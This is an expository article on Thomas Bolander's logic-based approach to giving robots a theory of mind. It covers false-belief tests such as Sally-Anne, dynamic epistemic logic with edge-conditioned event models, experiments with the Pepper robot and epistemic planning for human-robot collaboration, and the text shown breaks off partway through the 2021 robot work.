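# Thomas Bolander on theory of mind in robots and language models

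## The Sally-Anne test and Bolander's case for socially intelligent robots

Thomas Bolander is a professor of logic and artificial intelligence at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU). According to his DTU staff page, *Thomas Bolander*, his goal is computers and robots that can interact with people and other robots in a socially competent and flexible way. DTU's *Professor Thomas Bolander turns 50* (2022) credits him with creating epistemic planning, a branch of AI research in which a machine considers what others know and believe when it chooses its actions.

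Bolander wants machines to have what psychologists call *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions, desires and other mental states to others and to understand that these may differ from one's own. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Bolander's work deals mostly with beliefs, including false ones. People act on what they believe, so a machine that tracks only the facts will mispredict the actions of anyone who has the facts wrong.

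### The Sally-Anne test

A *false-belief task* tests whether a child can work out what someone with a wrong belief thinks or will do. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the method in 1983, and the Sally-Anne test is its best-known form. Bolander (2014), in *Seeing is Believing*, tells the story in five steps:

1. Sally and Anne are in a room with a basket and a box. Sally has a marble in her hand.
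2. Sally puts the marble in the basket.
3. Sally goes out.
4. Anne moves the marble to the box.
5. Sally comes back.

The experimenter then asks the child where Sally believes the marble is. The right answer is "in the basket", because Sally did not see Anne move the marble.

A child who answers "in the box" has reported where the marble really is. In his Danish public lecture *Socialt intelligente robotter*, Bolander (2019) illustrated how a machine would make the same mistake. The machine keeps a single record of who is in the room and where the marble is, and updates it at each step of the story. At the end, the record shows Sally in the room and the marble in the box, but contains nothing about what Sally saw. To pass, the machine needs a separate account of the room as Sally last knew it, which must not change when Anne moves the marble. It also needs an assumption about Sally's memory,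 that a belief persists over time unless the person comes to believe otherwise. The Roskilde logician Braüner (2013) calls this a principle of inertia in *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks*.

Most children above the age of four pass the Sally-Anne test. Younger children generally fail, and autistic children tend to be older when they pass. Braüner describes the same pattern for the Smarties task, in which a child finds pencils in a sweet tube and must say what her mother, who has not looked inside, will expect to find. The age threshold of four applies to tests that ask the child a direct question. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010), in *False-belief understanding in infants*, reviewed tests that record infants' spontaneous responses instead. The results suggest that children can attribute false beliefs in their second year.

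### Beliefs about beliefs

Sally's belief about the marble is a *first-order* belief, a belief about the physical world. A *second-order* belief is a belief about somebody else's first-order belief. Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, extend the definition upwards: an nth-order belief is a belief about another agent's belief of order n − 1. The order of a task is the order of the false belief that the child has to attribute to a character, which makes Sally-Anne a first-order task. (Bolander's early slides count differently. In a Toulouse talk, Bolander (2014), in *False-belief tasks and their formalisation*, called Sally-Anne second-order, because he included the observer's own belief about Sally.)

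His standard second-order example is the chocolate task. John and Mary are in a room with a bar of chocolate. John puts it in a drawer and leaves, then starts watching through the window without Mary noticing. Mary moves the chocolate to a box. Where does Mary believe that John believes the chocolate is?

The answer is "in the drawer". John correctly believes that the chocolate is in the box, but Mary is mistaken about what he believes. A child who reports either the chocolate's actual location or John's own belief about it will therefore say "box". Bolander adds a third-order question about where John believes that Mary believes that he believes the chocolate is. The answer is still the drawer, since John knows that Mary has not noticed him.

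### The hospital robot and the toddler

Bolander's talks often start with TUG, a box-shaped robot with no social sense that carries drugs between hospital wards and announces its own arrival. *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2010) describes the magazine's coverage of an ethnographic study of a hospital delivery robot by the computer scientist Bilge Mutlu. In his Helsinki talk *Seeing is Believing* (2016), Bolander quoted the magazine's account of how staff reacted. One, who was on the telephone, warned TUG that if it announced itself once more, "I'm going to kick you in your camera." Another made way for patients and resented a robot that "just barrels right on". TUG spoke in the same way whether the ward was quiet or busy.

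Hospital workers were divided over TUG, though Bolander's slides include only the complaints. According to *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post about the study, workers on the post-natal ward loved the robot and one called it "my buddy", while those on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying.

Bolander contrasts TUG with an 18-month-old child. In another Danish talk, *Matematikken i kunstig intelligens*, Bolander (2018) followed a slide on "antisocial hospital robots" with one on "social children", which had a film from experiments that Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello published in 2006. In the film, an adult with his arms full bumps into the closed doors of a cabinet, and a toddler goes over and opens them without being told to. Bolander told his Toulouse audience that TUG robots "ought to be more like the 18 months old child".

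In a talk with the same title as their paper, *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Bolander and Dissing (2020) said that to do the same, a robot must be able to plan, infer the adult's goal, and take the adult's perspective while planning. They listed planning and perspective-taking as available, and goal recognition as only partly solved. Adults help each other in this way all the time. In a talk abstract published by DTU Compute (2018), Bolander gives the examples of holding a door and passing the butter, where people see what someone wants and act without discussing it, which he calls implicit coordination.

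Not all of these cases involve beliefs. A rule about giving way would help a robot that barrels past people. The complaint from the person on the telephone is closer to Bolander's subject, since TUG kept repeating something that person already knew. Dissing and Bolander develop the point with an office robot. If an employee is searching for an object and the robot knows that the object is no longer where she left it, staying silent would be rude. But the robot becomes a nuisance if it keeps telling people where things are when they already know or are not looking for them. To decide whether to speak, it has to know what each person believes.

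The toddler fits the argument less well. At 18 months, he is more than two years younger than children usually are when they first pass the Sally-Anne test, so his helpfulness cannot depend on being able to pass it. No one in the cabinet scene holds a false belief, either. Bolander and Dissing see in the film a child who appears to understand what the adult wants and what the adult can do. The infant studies that Baillargeon and colleagues review would narrow the age gap, but the scene is still mainly evidence for the importance of recognising goals.

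### Is passing the test enough?

In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander argues that theory of mind is essential to human social intelligence, and therefore likely to be essential to the social intelligence of machines. False-belief tasks measure the strength of theory of mind in children, so a robot that deserves to be called socially intelligent "should at least be able to pass" them.

Bolander argues from humans to machines by analogy, and hedges the conclusion with "likely". He wants a reasoning engine for autonomous agents, and explicitly sets aside whether it reasons as humans do. The office robot example is arguably more convincing than the analogy, because it shows a job that a machine will do badly without some representation of other people's beliefs.

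"At least" makes passing a necessary condition, but there are good reasons not to treat it as sufficient. A programmer could write a program that answers "in the basket" to this one story and can do nothing else. Bolander guards against that by asking for a formalism that covers as many tasks as possible, with no strict limit on the order of belief. A subtler objection comes from *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013), which describes a simpler capacity that would explain systematic success on many false-belief tasks without representing beliefs as such. If they are right, passing does not show which capacity a system used. This is a serious worry for any system that people can judge only by its answers, but not much of one for a machine like Bolander's, whose builders explicitly program how it represents beliefs.

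A machine that represents beliefs has only part of a theory of mind. Dissing and Bolander write that passing a false-belief task is "not necessarily in itself important" for applications. They see the practical value in the belief tracking behind the answer, and leave intentions and desires to future work. Three years later, in *From Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Socially Intelligent Robots*, Bolander (2023) still listed attention, goals and intentions as open questions, which is a large gap for a project that takes the toddler as its model.

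### Possible worlds

To write beliefs down, Bolander uses a standard tool of epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. A *possible world* is one way the relevant facts could be. An *epistemic state* is a set of such worlds, one of them the actual world, with links showing which worlds each agent considers possible. An agent believes a statement when it is true in all the worlds that the agent considers possible. If Bᵢφ stands for "agent i believes φ", and w Rᵢ v for "in world w, agent i considers world v possible", the definition is:

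Bᵢφ is true in w if and only if φ is true in every world v such that w Rᵢ v.

Bolander (2021) gives a small example in *Theory of Mind and Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* with a robot, a human, a cube and two boxes. The cube is in box 1 in world 1, which is the actual world, and in box 2 in world 2. The robot considers only world 1 possible, so it correctly believes that the cube is in box 1. The human cannot tell which world she is in, so she considers both worlds possible. She believes only what is true in both, so she believes that the cube is in one of the boxes but has no belief about which one.

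Her ignorance becomes a false belief if she considers only world 2 possible while world 1 remains the actual one. The cube is then in box 2 in every world she considers possible, so she believes it is there and is wrong, just as Sally is wrong about the marble.

The same links also represent nested beliefs. The robot's link from world 1 leads back to world 1, and the human's link from there leads to world 2, so the robot believes that the human believes the cube is in box 2. Each further order of belief means following one more link, so these two worlds are enough to represent what both agents believe at every order.

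Under this definition, an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, a known drawback that logicians call logical omniscience. If φ is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, and φ implies ψ in all of them, then ψ is also true in all of them. Braüner considers this implausible for human beings and chose a proof system that does not assume it. A robot using possible worlds models Sally as having drawn every conclusion that follows from her beliefs. This is harmless with one marble and two containers, but it could mislead a robot whose human colleagues face harder inferences.

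### Earlier machines

Others had gotten machines through false-belief tasks before Bolander did. In his 2014 paper, he compares six earlier systems by the highest order of belief each could handle. In 2008, Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord built Edd Hifeng, a character in the online world Second Life. It reasoned in the event calculus, a logic of events and their effects over time, and could handle only first-order beliefs.

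Leonardo, a physical robot by Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues, had the same limit. Dissing and Bolander explain that the robot kept a separate store of beliefs for each person and updated each store only with what it judged that person had seen. This works for the Sally-Anne test because Sally's store stays unchanged while she is out of the room. Representing Mary's belief about John's belief would require a store within a store. Programmers could in principle nest the stores to some fixed depth, but Dissing and Bolander found no system of this type that did so. Michal Sindlar's virtual agents also handled only first-order beliefs, while CRIBB, a program from 2000, handled beliefs up to second order.

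The other two systems in the comparison have no upper bound. One is a 2013 model in ACT-R, a general computer model of human cognition. The other is Braüner's hybrid logic, which extends ordinary modal logic with names for particular points of view and an operator for "from this point of view, φ is true". To prove the right answer in the Smarties task, one shifts to the mother's point of view, reasons from there, and carries the result back. Braüner's 2013 paper covers only first-order tasks. *Second-order false-belief tasks* (Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya, 2016) extends the analysis to four second-order tasks.

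Unlimited order was therefore not unique to Bolander's approach, and CRIBB, Leonardo and Sindlar's agents could all recognise goals, which his formalism did not attempt. Its distinctive strength was planning. Of the five approaches Bolander compared in Toulouse, only his own, published with Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen in 2011, supported planning, though he thought several of the others could perhaps be extended to do so. An agent that plans can use Sally's belief to choose its actions, as well as report it. In Bolander's example, Anne sets out to deceive Sally by asking her to step outside and moving the marble while she is gone.

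## Writing the Sally-Anne test in logic, 2014–2018

Possible worlds can represent what Sally believes at one moment, but in the Sally-Anne test her belief becomes false because of something that happens while she is away. Bolander's 2014 paper "Seeing is Believing" therefore uses *dynamic epistemic logic* (DEL), which adds a way of describing actions and a rule for calculating what everyone believes after them. He published an extended version in 2018, in a volume on Jaakko Hintikka, the Finnish logician who founded epistemic logic.

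In his Helsinki talk, Bolander said he chose DEL because it can deal with beliefs about beliefs to any depth and can model arbitrary actions explicitly. Ordinary epistemic logic can also nest beliefs to any depth, but it describes a fixed situation, so it cannot express that Anne moved the marble without Sally seeing.

Bolander wanted the formalisation to cover many tasks and also to be *faithful*, meaning that each action in the story should correspond naturally to an action in the logic, and finding that action should not take ingenuity. Standard DEL does not meet this requirement, and Bolander made most of his additions to it for that reason.

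### Event models and the product update

DEL describes an action with an *event model*, which Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced in 1998. It looks much like an epistemic state, with possible events in place of possible worlds. It consists of:

- a set of events, one of which is the actual event;
- links for each agent, where e Qᵢ f means that when e happens, agent i considers it possible that f is happening;
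- a *precondition* for each event, which must be true in a world for the event to happen there;
- a *postcondition* for each event, which lists the facts that the event makes true or false.

Postconditions were a later addition. Without them an action can change what people believe, but it cannot move a marble.

Anne's secret move needs two events. In e₀, the actual event, the marble goes from the basket to the box. In e₁, nothing happens. Neither has a precondition. Anne's link from e₀ leads back to e₀, because she knows what she is doing. Sally's link from e₀ leads to e₁, because she believes nothing is happening. Both agents' links from e₁ lead back to e₁.

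The *product update* combines an epistemic state with an event model to give the next state:

- **Worlds.** The new worlds are all pairs (w, e) in which the precondition of e is true in w. The new actual world pairs the old actual world with the actual event.
- **Links.** Agent i has a link from (w, e) to (v, f) if and only if w Rᵢ v and e Qᵢ f.
- **Facts.** A fact is true in (w, e) if the postcondition of e makes it true, or if it was true in w and the postcondition does not make it false.

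Under the rule for links, an agent considers (v, f) possible if she already thought the world might be v and now thinks the event might be f.

### The test in four actions

Let p stand for "Sally is in the room", t for "the marble is in the basket" and x for "the marble is in the box". At the start there is one world, w, in which only p is true, since Sally is holding the marble. Both agents consider only w possible.

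When Sally puts the marble into the basket, leaves, or comes back, both agents know what is happening, so each action needs only one event. These events make t true, p false and p true again, respectively. Anne's move has two events, e₀ and e₁, and pairing each with the single world of the current state gives two worlds. The marble is in the box in the pair with e₀ (w in the table) and still in the basket in the pair with e₁ (v).

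| After this step | Worlds and what is true in them | Sally's links | Anne's links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | w: p | w → w | w → w |
| Sally puts the marble into the basket | w: p, t | w → w | w → w |
| Sally leaves | w: t | w → w | w → w |
| Anne moves the marble | w: x; v: t | w → v, v → v | w → w, v → v |
| Sally returns | w: p, x; v: p, t | w → v, v → v | w → w, v → v |

The actual world is w throughout. In the last row the marble is in the box, but Sally considers only world v possible, where the marble is in the basket. So ¬t ∧ B_S t is true in w (¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and"), and a machine that has calculated this state can answer "in the basket".

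In the final state, Anne's link from v leads back to v, so Sally also believes, wrongly, that Anne believes the marble is in the basket. Sally's belief about the marble persists while she is out without a separate principle of inertia. The event she thinks is happening changes nothing, so the product update copies the old facts into the world she considers possible.

### Two problems

Bolander then finds two faults with this derivation. One is that he does not explain where the event models come from. In the story, we learn only that Anne transfers the marble to the box. To write the event model, someone had to work out that Sally would miss the transfer and think nothing was happening, and working that out is most of what the test is meant to measure. The formalisation is therefore not faithful.

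The other fault appears if Sally never leaves. She puts the marble into the basket, stays, and watches Anne move it to the box. The actions in this shorter story should have the same event models as before. But applying them gives the state in the last row of the table, the same result as when Sally leaves and comes back. She believes that the marble is in the basket even though she has just seen it go into the box.

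Both faults have the same source. The event model for Anne's move has Sally's ignorance built into it, but whether Sally notices the move depends on where she is at the time. Other researchers have made the same complaint, including Rajaratnam (2021), who considers it a major disadvantage of DEL for describing planning problems that modellers specify actions directly as event models, which mix an action's effects with who observes it.

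### Who sees whom

Bolander's repair has two parts. The first is the *edge-conditioned event model*, in which each link between events carries a condition. Qᵢ(e, f) is now a formula, and the rule for links becomes:

Agent i has a link from (w, e) to (v, f) if and only if w Rᵢ v and Qᵢ(e, f) is true in w.

Sally's link from e₀ back to e₀ can then carry the condition p, and her link from e₀ to e₁ can carry the condition ¬p. She sees the move if she is in the room and thinks that nothing happens if she is not. The same event model works for both versions of the story.

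The second part replaces p with more general *observability propositions*. The proposition i∢j means that agent i sees agent j, and so observes everything that j does. Hans van Ditmarsch and colleagues had brought a similar idea into DEL in 2013, but their version recorded only whether an agent was paying attention to everything. Bolander needed to represent one person watching another without being seen.

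He also made these propositions about observability part of the worlds themselves, whereas some earlier systems had put observability into separate axioms. Agents can therefore have beliefs about who is watching, including false ones, and a person can fail to see that someone is watching her.

With these two additions, Bolander needs only two kinds of action:

- **do(i, φ)**: agent i makes φ true. Agent i and everyone who sees i observe this. Everyone else thinks that nothing happens.
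- **oc(φ)**: the facts about who sees whom change to φ. The agents whose own view changes notice, and so does anyone who sees one of them. Everyone else thinks that nothing happens.

The title of the paper comes from the rule for do: an agent who sees i make φ true comes to believe φ. The whole Sally-Anne story, after an initial state in which Sally and Anne see each other, is now:

- do(S, t): the marble goes into the basket;
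- oc(¬S∢A ∧ ¬A∢S): Sally walks out, so she and Anne stop seeing each other;
- do(A, ¬t ∧ x): Anne moves the marble;
- oc(S∢A ∧ A∢S): Sally is back, and they see each other again.

Sally ends up with the same false belief as before. In the shorter story, S∢A is still true when Anne moves the marble, so Sally comes to believe x, as she should.

The new version is much closer to being faithful. "Anne transfers the marble to the box" becomes do(A, ¬t ∧ x), regardless of who is watching. Someone still has to read the story and decide that leaving a room means two people stop seeing each other, and Bolander concedes that this step cannot be fully automated.

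### The chocolate task

The chocolate task is a better test of the repair, because Mary is wrong about what John can see. With J and M for John and Mary, d for "the chocolate is in the drawer" and x now for "the chocolate is in the box", the story is:

- do(J, d): John puts the chocolate away;
- oc(¬J∢M ∧ ¬M∢J): he goes out, and neither sees the other;
- oc(J∢M): he can see Mary again, but she cannot see him;
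- do(M, ¬d ∧ x): Mary moves the chocolate.

After the first two actions there is one world, in which the chocolate is in the drawer and neither person sees the other. Then John starts watching through the window. He knows that he is watching, but Mary does not see him and thinks that nothing has happened. The state now contains two worlds, one in which John is watching and one in which he is not. John considers only the first possible, and Mary only the second.

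When Mary moves the chocolate, the product update gives three worlds that matter:

| World | What is true in it | John's link | Mary's link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a (actual) | chocolate in the box, John sees Mary | a → a | a → b |
| b | chocolate in the box, John does not see Mary | b → c | b → b |
| c | chocolate in the drawer, John does not see Mary | c → c | c → c |

Following Mary's link from a to b, and then John's link from b to c, shows where Mary believes that John believes the chocolate is. In c it is in the drawer, which is the right answer. The third-order question starts with John's link from a, which leads back to a, so the answer is again the drawer and no further states need to be calculated.

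Bolander proves that no standard event model with two events could have produced this state, because John's link has to differ between worlds. In world a he sees the chocolate move, so the event of moving it must have a link for John back to itself. In world b, which is how Mary imagines things, he does not see it move, so the same event must not have that link. A standard event has the link either in every world or in none, but a conditional link can depend on whether J∢M is true.

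The smallest standard event model that works has three events: Mary moving the chocolate with John watching, Mary moving it unwatched, and nothing happening. To write it down, a modeller would first have to work out what Mary wrongly believes about John, which is the result the logic was supposed to produce.

The reduction in events grows with the number of people. A standard event model needs a separate event for each combination of who is watching among the n − 1 people who aren't acting, plus one for nothing happening. That makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events, or 513 for ten people, while Bolander's version always has two.

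In 2014 Bolander left the general proof to a later paper. *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) supplied one for a more general version, with a condition at each end of a link. It proved that edge-conditioned and standard event models are equally expressive, so the conditions add no new kinds of update. Converting a standard model to an edge-conditioned one increases its size at most linearly, but the reverse conversion can increase it exponentially. Pham, Son and Pontelli also use edge-conditioned models to define a language for reasoning about actions whose observers are uncertain.

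### What the two actions leave out

Bolander claims that his formalism can handle false-belief tasks of any order, but in 2014 he had worked through only one first-order and one second-order task and left the proof to future work. He points out that he went from the first-order task to the second-order one "at no extra cost", which standard DEL does not allow.

A clearer limit is that do and oc cannot represent lies, which several well-known tasks depend on. In the birthday puppy task, for example, a mother misleads her son about his present. Truthful announcements would be easy to add as events whose precondition is the announced statement, which eliminates worlds where the statement is false.

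DEL in this form cannot let Sally recover from her false belief when she learns the truth. If someone truthfully tells her at the end of the story that the marble is not in the basket, this eliminates world v, the only world she considered possible. By definition, she believes whatever is true in every world she considers possible. With no such worlds left, that includes every statement, even contradictions.

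As a remedy, Bolander proposed *plausibility models*, which rank worlds by how plausible an agent finds them, so that the agent can fall back on another world if the one she finds most plausible turns out to be wrong. In 2020, Bolander and Dissing still listed this as future work.

### The modeller's point of view

Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya (2015), logicians who work on the same tasks, observe in *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic* that Bolander models the reasoning from a global perspective, "that is, from the perspective of the ...". Their own approach takes the perspective of the person doing the reasoning. They present this as a difference in method and do not attempt a detailed comparison, but it points to an assumption in Bolander's derivation, which is that whoever calculates the final state knows which world is the actual one. A child who has watched the whole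 story knows this, but Sally does not, and neither does a robot that was facing the wrong way when Anne moved the marble.

Braüner and colleagues treat shifting perspective as the basic step in the reasoning. In the second-order version of the Sally-Anne test, the child has to adopt Anne's point of view while she is adopting Sally's, so their proof for the second-order task contains their proof for the first-order one. Joining the two requires the extra rule that if ψ follows from φ, then someone who believes φ also believes ψ. They think the need for this rule supports the view that children go through a conceptual change between passing first-order tasks at about age four and second-order tasks at about six.

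Bolander's formalism needs no new rule for the second-order task, which is an advantage in a reasoning engine. It would be a weakness in a theory of child development, because the formalism doesn't explain why children take another two years to pass that task.

The complaint about perspective has a fairly good reply. Belardinelli and colleagues say they present their own example from an external perspective for simplicity. If an agent inside the situation were using the logic, they would apply a *perspective shift* and consider only that agent's perspective. In the final Sally-Anne state, this means starting from v, the world that Sally considers possible, instead of from w. All the links from v lead back to v, so Sally sees a single world in which the marble is in the basket and nobody is mistaken.

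Anyone who has the outside view can therefore get the inside view, but Sally cannot get from v back to w. A robot in her position could not correct its false belief either, for the same reason. Bolander and Dissing acknowledge this when they write that their robot is "assumed omniscient".

### Idealised reasoners

In *Towards a logical formalisation of Theory of Mind* (2019), Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada, two logicians at the University of Amsterdam, doubt that epistemic logic suits real people. They repeat the familiar complaint about logical omniscience and add that the usual logics of belief give agents perfect insight into their own beliefs. The second complaint applies less directly to Bolander, who places no general conditions on the links, although the agents in both of his worked examples have such insight.

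Their more fundamental objection is to the size of the epistemic state. Reading off a belief is easy in DEL because the state already contains every alternative that any agent considers possible or attributes to another agent. People might not hold such a large structure in their heads.

Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada take the opposite approach, keeping the records simple and making the question harder to answer. Their model stores a list of past moments, recording for each only where the objects were and who could see what. To decide whether Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, the model goes back to the latest moment when Anne could see Sally and Sally could see the marble. That was just before Sally left, when the marble was in the basket, so the answer is yes. Each further order of belief adds another condition to check and may require searching further back. This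 would explain why people find higher-order questions harder, which Bolander's model does not try to explain. Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada also argue that their model meets both of Bolander's criteria, robustness and faithfulness.

Because their language is simple, agents can have beliefs only about the state of a particular object, or about other agents' beliefs of that kind. It cannot express that someone believes a cube is in one of two boxes without believing which, or that Mary believes John is not watching her. Anne needs a belief like Mary's to plan to deceive Sally. Like do and oc, the basic version also cannot handle lies.

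Bolander's more direct answer is that he was building a reasoning engine, not trying to model people. An engine's state can be too large for a person to hold in mind, as long as it fits in a computer. Braüner and colleagues, like the Amsterdam pair, want a logic that helps explain how people behave, including where they struggle.

This answers the objection as far as the robot's own reasoning goes. But the robot is modelling people, and it will predict them badly if its model makes them too perfect. Under the definition of i∢j, anyone who sees Anne notices everything she does and remembers it, whereas a real colleague could be looking straight at her and not notice her move the marble.

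Belardinelli and colleagues relax this assumption. In their logic, agents learn only the parts of an event that they attend to, and they can be wrong about their own attention. In their example, Ann reviews a job applicant's CV and believes that she will pay attention to all of it, but she takes in the publications and overlooks the applicant's contributions to diversity. An AI agent checking for bias does not know what she attended to, but it can represent the possibility that she missed something and believes she missed nothing. Attention limits only what agents learn from new events. They still believe every logical consequence of what they already believe.

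## A robot that reasons about what people believe, 2020–2021

In 2020 Lasse Dissing and Bolander implemented this logic on Pepper, a humanoid robot made by Softbank Robotics. Pepper stands at a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes with lids. Two people behind the table play Sally and Anne. They can move cubes in and out of the boxes and leave or enter the room in any order. At any point someone can ask the robot who believes what.

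### From camera to answer

Two depth cameras stand on tripods next to the robot, one pointed at the table and the other at the people. Neural networks recognise faces and track body poses. When the robot sees an unknown face, it asks for the person's name and learns it. The cubes and boxes carry printed markers that the software can read reliably, so the robot does not have to recognise the objects by their appearance. The system uses this information to maintain a three-dimensional map of where everything is.

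Hand-written rules turn changes in the map into events. If someone's hand enters a small sphere around a cube, that person has picked it up. If the cube then disappears at the opening of a box, the person has put it in that box. The system also registers when a person enters or leaves its view.

Each event then becomes a DEL action. Bolander and Dissing merge the earlier do and oc into one kind of action, i:X, in which person i brings about a list of changes X. If B is the person playing Anne, she moves the red cube from box 1 to box 2 in two actions:

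- B: −In(red, box 1)
- B: +In(red, box 2)

The system uses the product update to apply each action to the epistemic state. A simple rule determines who observes the action: people in view all see each other, and a person who has left neither sees anyone nor is seen by anyone.

When someone asks a question, speech recognition transcribes it and a grammar translates it into a query. "Where does A believe the red cube is?" becomes B_A In(red, x), and the system looks for the values of x that make this true. At the end of the Sally-Anne story, the answer is box 1, although the cube is in box 2. A question about what A believes that B believes only needs one more operator, as in B_A B_B In(red, x).

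### The trials

Bolander and Dissing recruited 50 people who did not know the robot and ran 25 Sally-Anne experiments, in different rooms and under different lighting. The robot identified the false belief correctly in all 25. But in most experiments, the participants had to repeat at least one action because the system had missed it, usually when someone moved a cube so fast that its marker blurred.

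The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how the robot would do outside the laboratory. Because participants repeated whatever the robot had missed, the logic always received a correct account of the story, from which it provably gives the right answer. The trials really tested perception, which failed at least once in most runs. An office worker won't repeat a movement that the robot misses, so the robot will end up with a false belief of its own, which the system assumes never happens.

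The second-order task was new, and involved three people:

1. The red cube is in box 1, and A, B and C are in the room. A leaves.
2. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves.
3. C moves it back to box 1.
4. A returns, moves the cube to box 2 and leaves again.

A and B now both correctly believe that the cube is in box 2. But A did not see B move it, so A thinks that B still believes it is in box 1. B makes the same mistake about A. When asked where A believes that B believes the cube is, the robot answered "in box 1". It could not have got this answer from the cube's location or from B's actual belief.

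Dissing and Bolander designed this task on paper and only later acted it out in front of the robot, which they had not programmed for it. They do not say how many trials they ran. To their knowledge, no robot had passed a higher-order false-belief task before. They report demonstrations only up to second order, and they base their claim to cover every order on the logic.

C's move in step 3 matters because, without it, A would have come back and found the cube in the wrong box, and the robot's logic cannot represent someone discovering that she was wrong.

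### What the builders supplied

Dissing and Bolander supplied the logic, the rules for recognising actions, the grammar for questions and the rule about who sees whom, so the robot learned none of its reasoning about beliefs. They regard this as an advantage over machine learning, because they can prove that the robot will pass any task made up of supported actions, even a task it has never seen, as long as it perceives the actions correctly.

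The only supported actions, though, are moving cubes in and out of boxes and entering or leaving the room. The rule about who sees whom also excludes the chocolate task, in which John watches Mary through a window without her noticing. If the cameras detected John, the robot would conclude from the rule that Mary sees him too. Bolander's logic can represent one-way watching, but the robot's perception system can't report it. They write that the simplification isn't strictly necessary, but without it the robot would have to work out where each person is looking.

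They also say that the system has no limit on the number of boxes, cubes, people or actions, and that it ran in real time, at 50 Hz, in their small scenarios. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) proved that the general problem of deciding whether a statement about beliefs is true after a series of DEL actions is PSPACE-complete. This means the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Bolander's formalisation of false-belief tasks is an instance of this problem, but a table with a few cubes may never produce the hard cases.

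### Speaking up

The robot can also use what it knows about people's beliefs to decide when to talk. If person i says "I have come to pick up object c", it runs the query

In(c, x) ∧ ¬Bᵢ In(c, x),

which looks for a box x that contains c without i believing so. If it finds one, it tells the person where the object is, and otherwise it stays quiet. Dissing and Bolander describe this as a check for a false belief. It would also pick out someone with no belief about the object at all, who presumably would want to know too.

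In a second version, the person says nothing. When she reaches towards a box, the robot takes this as a sign that she wants something in it, and checks whether she wrongly believes that some cube is there. If so, it says, "If you are looking for cube c, it is now in box", followed by the box's number. This is the office robot's job on a very small scale. The inference from reaching to wanting is again a hand-written rule. The paper reports no trials of either version.

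In their June 2020 talk, Bolander and Dissing gave another example. Lasse leaves while Thomas stays with the cubes. If Thomas then says that he wants two cubes in the same box, the robot does nothing. When Lasse comes back and says the same thing, the robot replies, "It is already true".

### Planning from someone else's perspective

With fixed rules, the robot can help only in the situations its builders thought of. Dissing and Bolander suggest *epistemic planning* as a more general way to decide what to tell whom. In this approach, which Bolander and Andersen introduced in 2011, a planning task consists of an initial epistemic state s₀, a finite set of actions and a goal γ. A plan is a sequence of actions α₁, …, αₙ, each of which is possible in the state that the previous ones produce, such that

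s₀ ⊗ α₁ ⊗ … ⊗ αₙ ⊨ γ,

where ⊗ is the product update and ⊨ means that γ is true in the resulting state. The goal can be about the physical world, about what people know, or both.

Bolander (2020) gives a small example in the conference tutorial *Epistemic Planning*. A cube is in box 1. The robot knows this, but the human knows only that it is in box 1 or box 2. The goal is for the human to be holding the cube.

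The shortest plan has one step, in which the human picks up the cube from box 1. An ordinary planner would accept this plan because the cube is in box 1, but the human doesn't know which box to go to.

The planner finds the problem through a *perspective shift*. The robot's state marks only one world as possibly actual, the one with the cube in box 1. To shift to the human's perspective, the planner marks every world that she considers possible, which adds the one with the cube in box 2. An action is applicable only if it can happen in every marked world. In the second world, box 1 has no cube to pick up, so the planner rejects the plan.

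The robot could instead fetch the cube and hand it over, or announce that the cube is in box 1 and leave the human to pick it up. If speaking takes less effort than moving things, the announcement is the only optimal plan. It follows from the goal, the effort each action takes and what the human does not know, without any rule that the robot should be informative.

Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*, added perspective shifts to epistemic planning so that agents with a shared goal would not have to negotiate a plan first. They call the result *implicit coordination*. Let Kᵢφ mean "agent i knows φ", and let ((i:α))φ mean that i can do α and that φ will be true afterwards. The announcement plan is implicitly coordinated because

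s₀ ⊨ K_r((r:announce)) K_h((h:pick up)) In(cube, h).

In words, the robot (r) knows that it can make the announcement, and that the human (h) will then know that she can pick up the cube and have it. Each agent knows on its turn that the rest of the plan will work.

This doesn't guarantee that the robot and the human will follow the same plan. After the announcement, the human might wait for the robot to bring her the cube while the robot waits for her to get it. In 2023 Bolander still listed "implicit coordination done right", with agents recognising each other's goals, as an open question.

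### The 2021 robot

In *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021) implemented implicit coordination on an extended version of the Pepper system. In their opening example, a woman asks a robot to help her find her glasses, and the robot plans to find them and then tell her where they are. If she finds them first, a robot that cannot take her perspective may still carry out its plan and tell her that the glasses are in her hands.

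To avoid this, their planner computes a *policy*, which assigns actions to states, so that the robot can respond to what the human does. The policy has to succeed however the execution goes, judged at each step from the perspective of whoever acts next. The agents must also end up with common knowledge that the goal has been reached, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Otherwise one agent might keep working after another has finished the job.

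The robot then runs a loop in which it updates the epistemic state with each action it observes, including its own, and carries out its next action if the policy specifies one. If it is someone else's turn, the robot waits. If the human has done something the policy does not cover, the robot makes a new plan from the current state.

They tried this on two tasks. In the first, the robot and a human are each looking for their own cube in four closed boxes, and each can reach two of the boxes. The planner found a policy in which the robot looks into the boxes it can reach and tells the human if it finds her cube. It does not mention other cubes, which she doesn't need.

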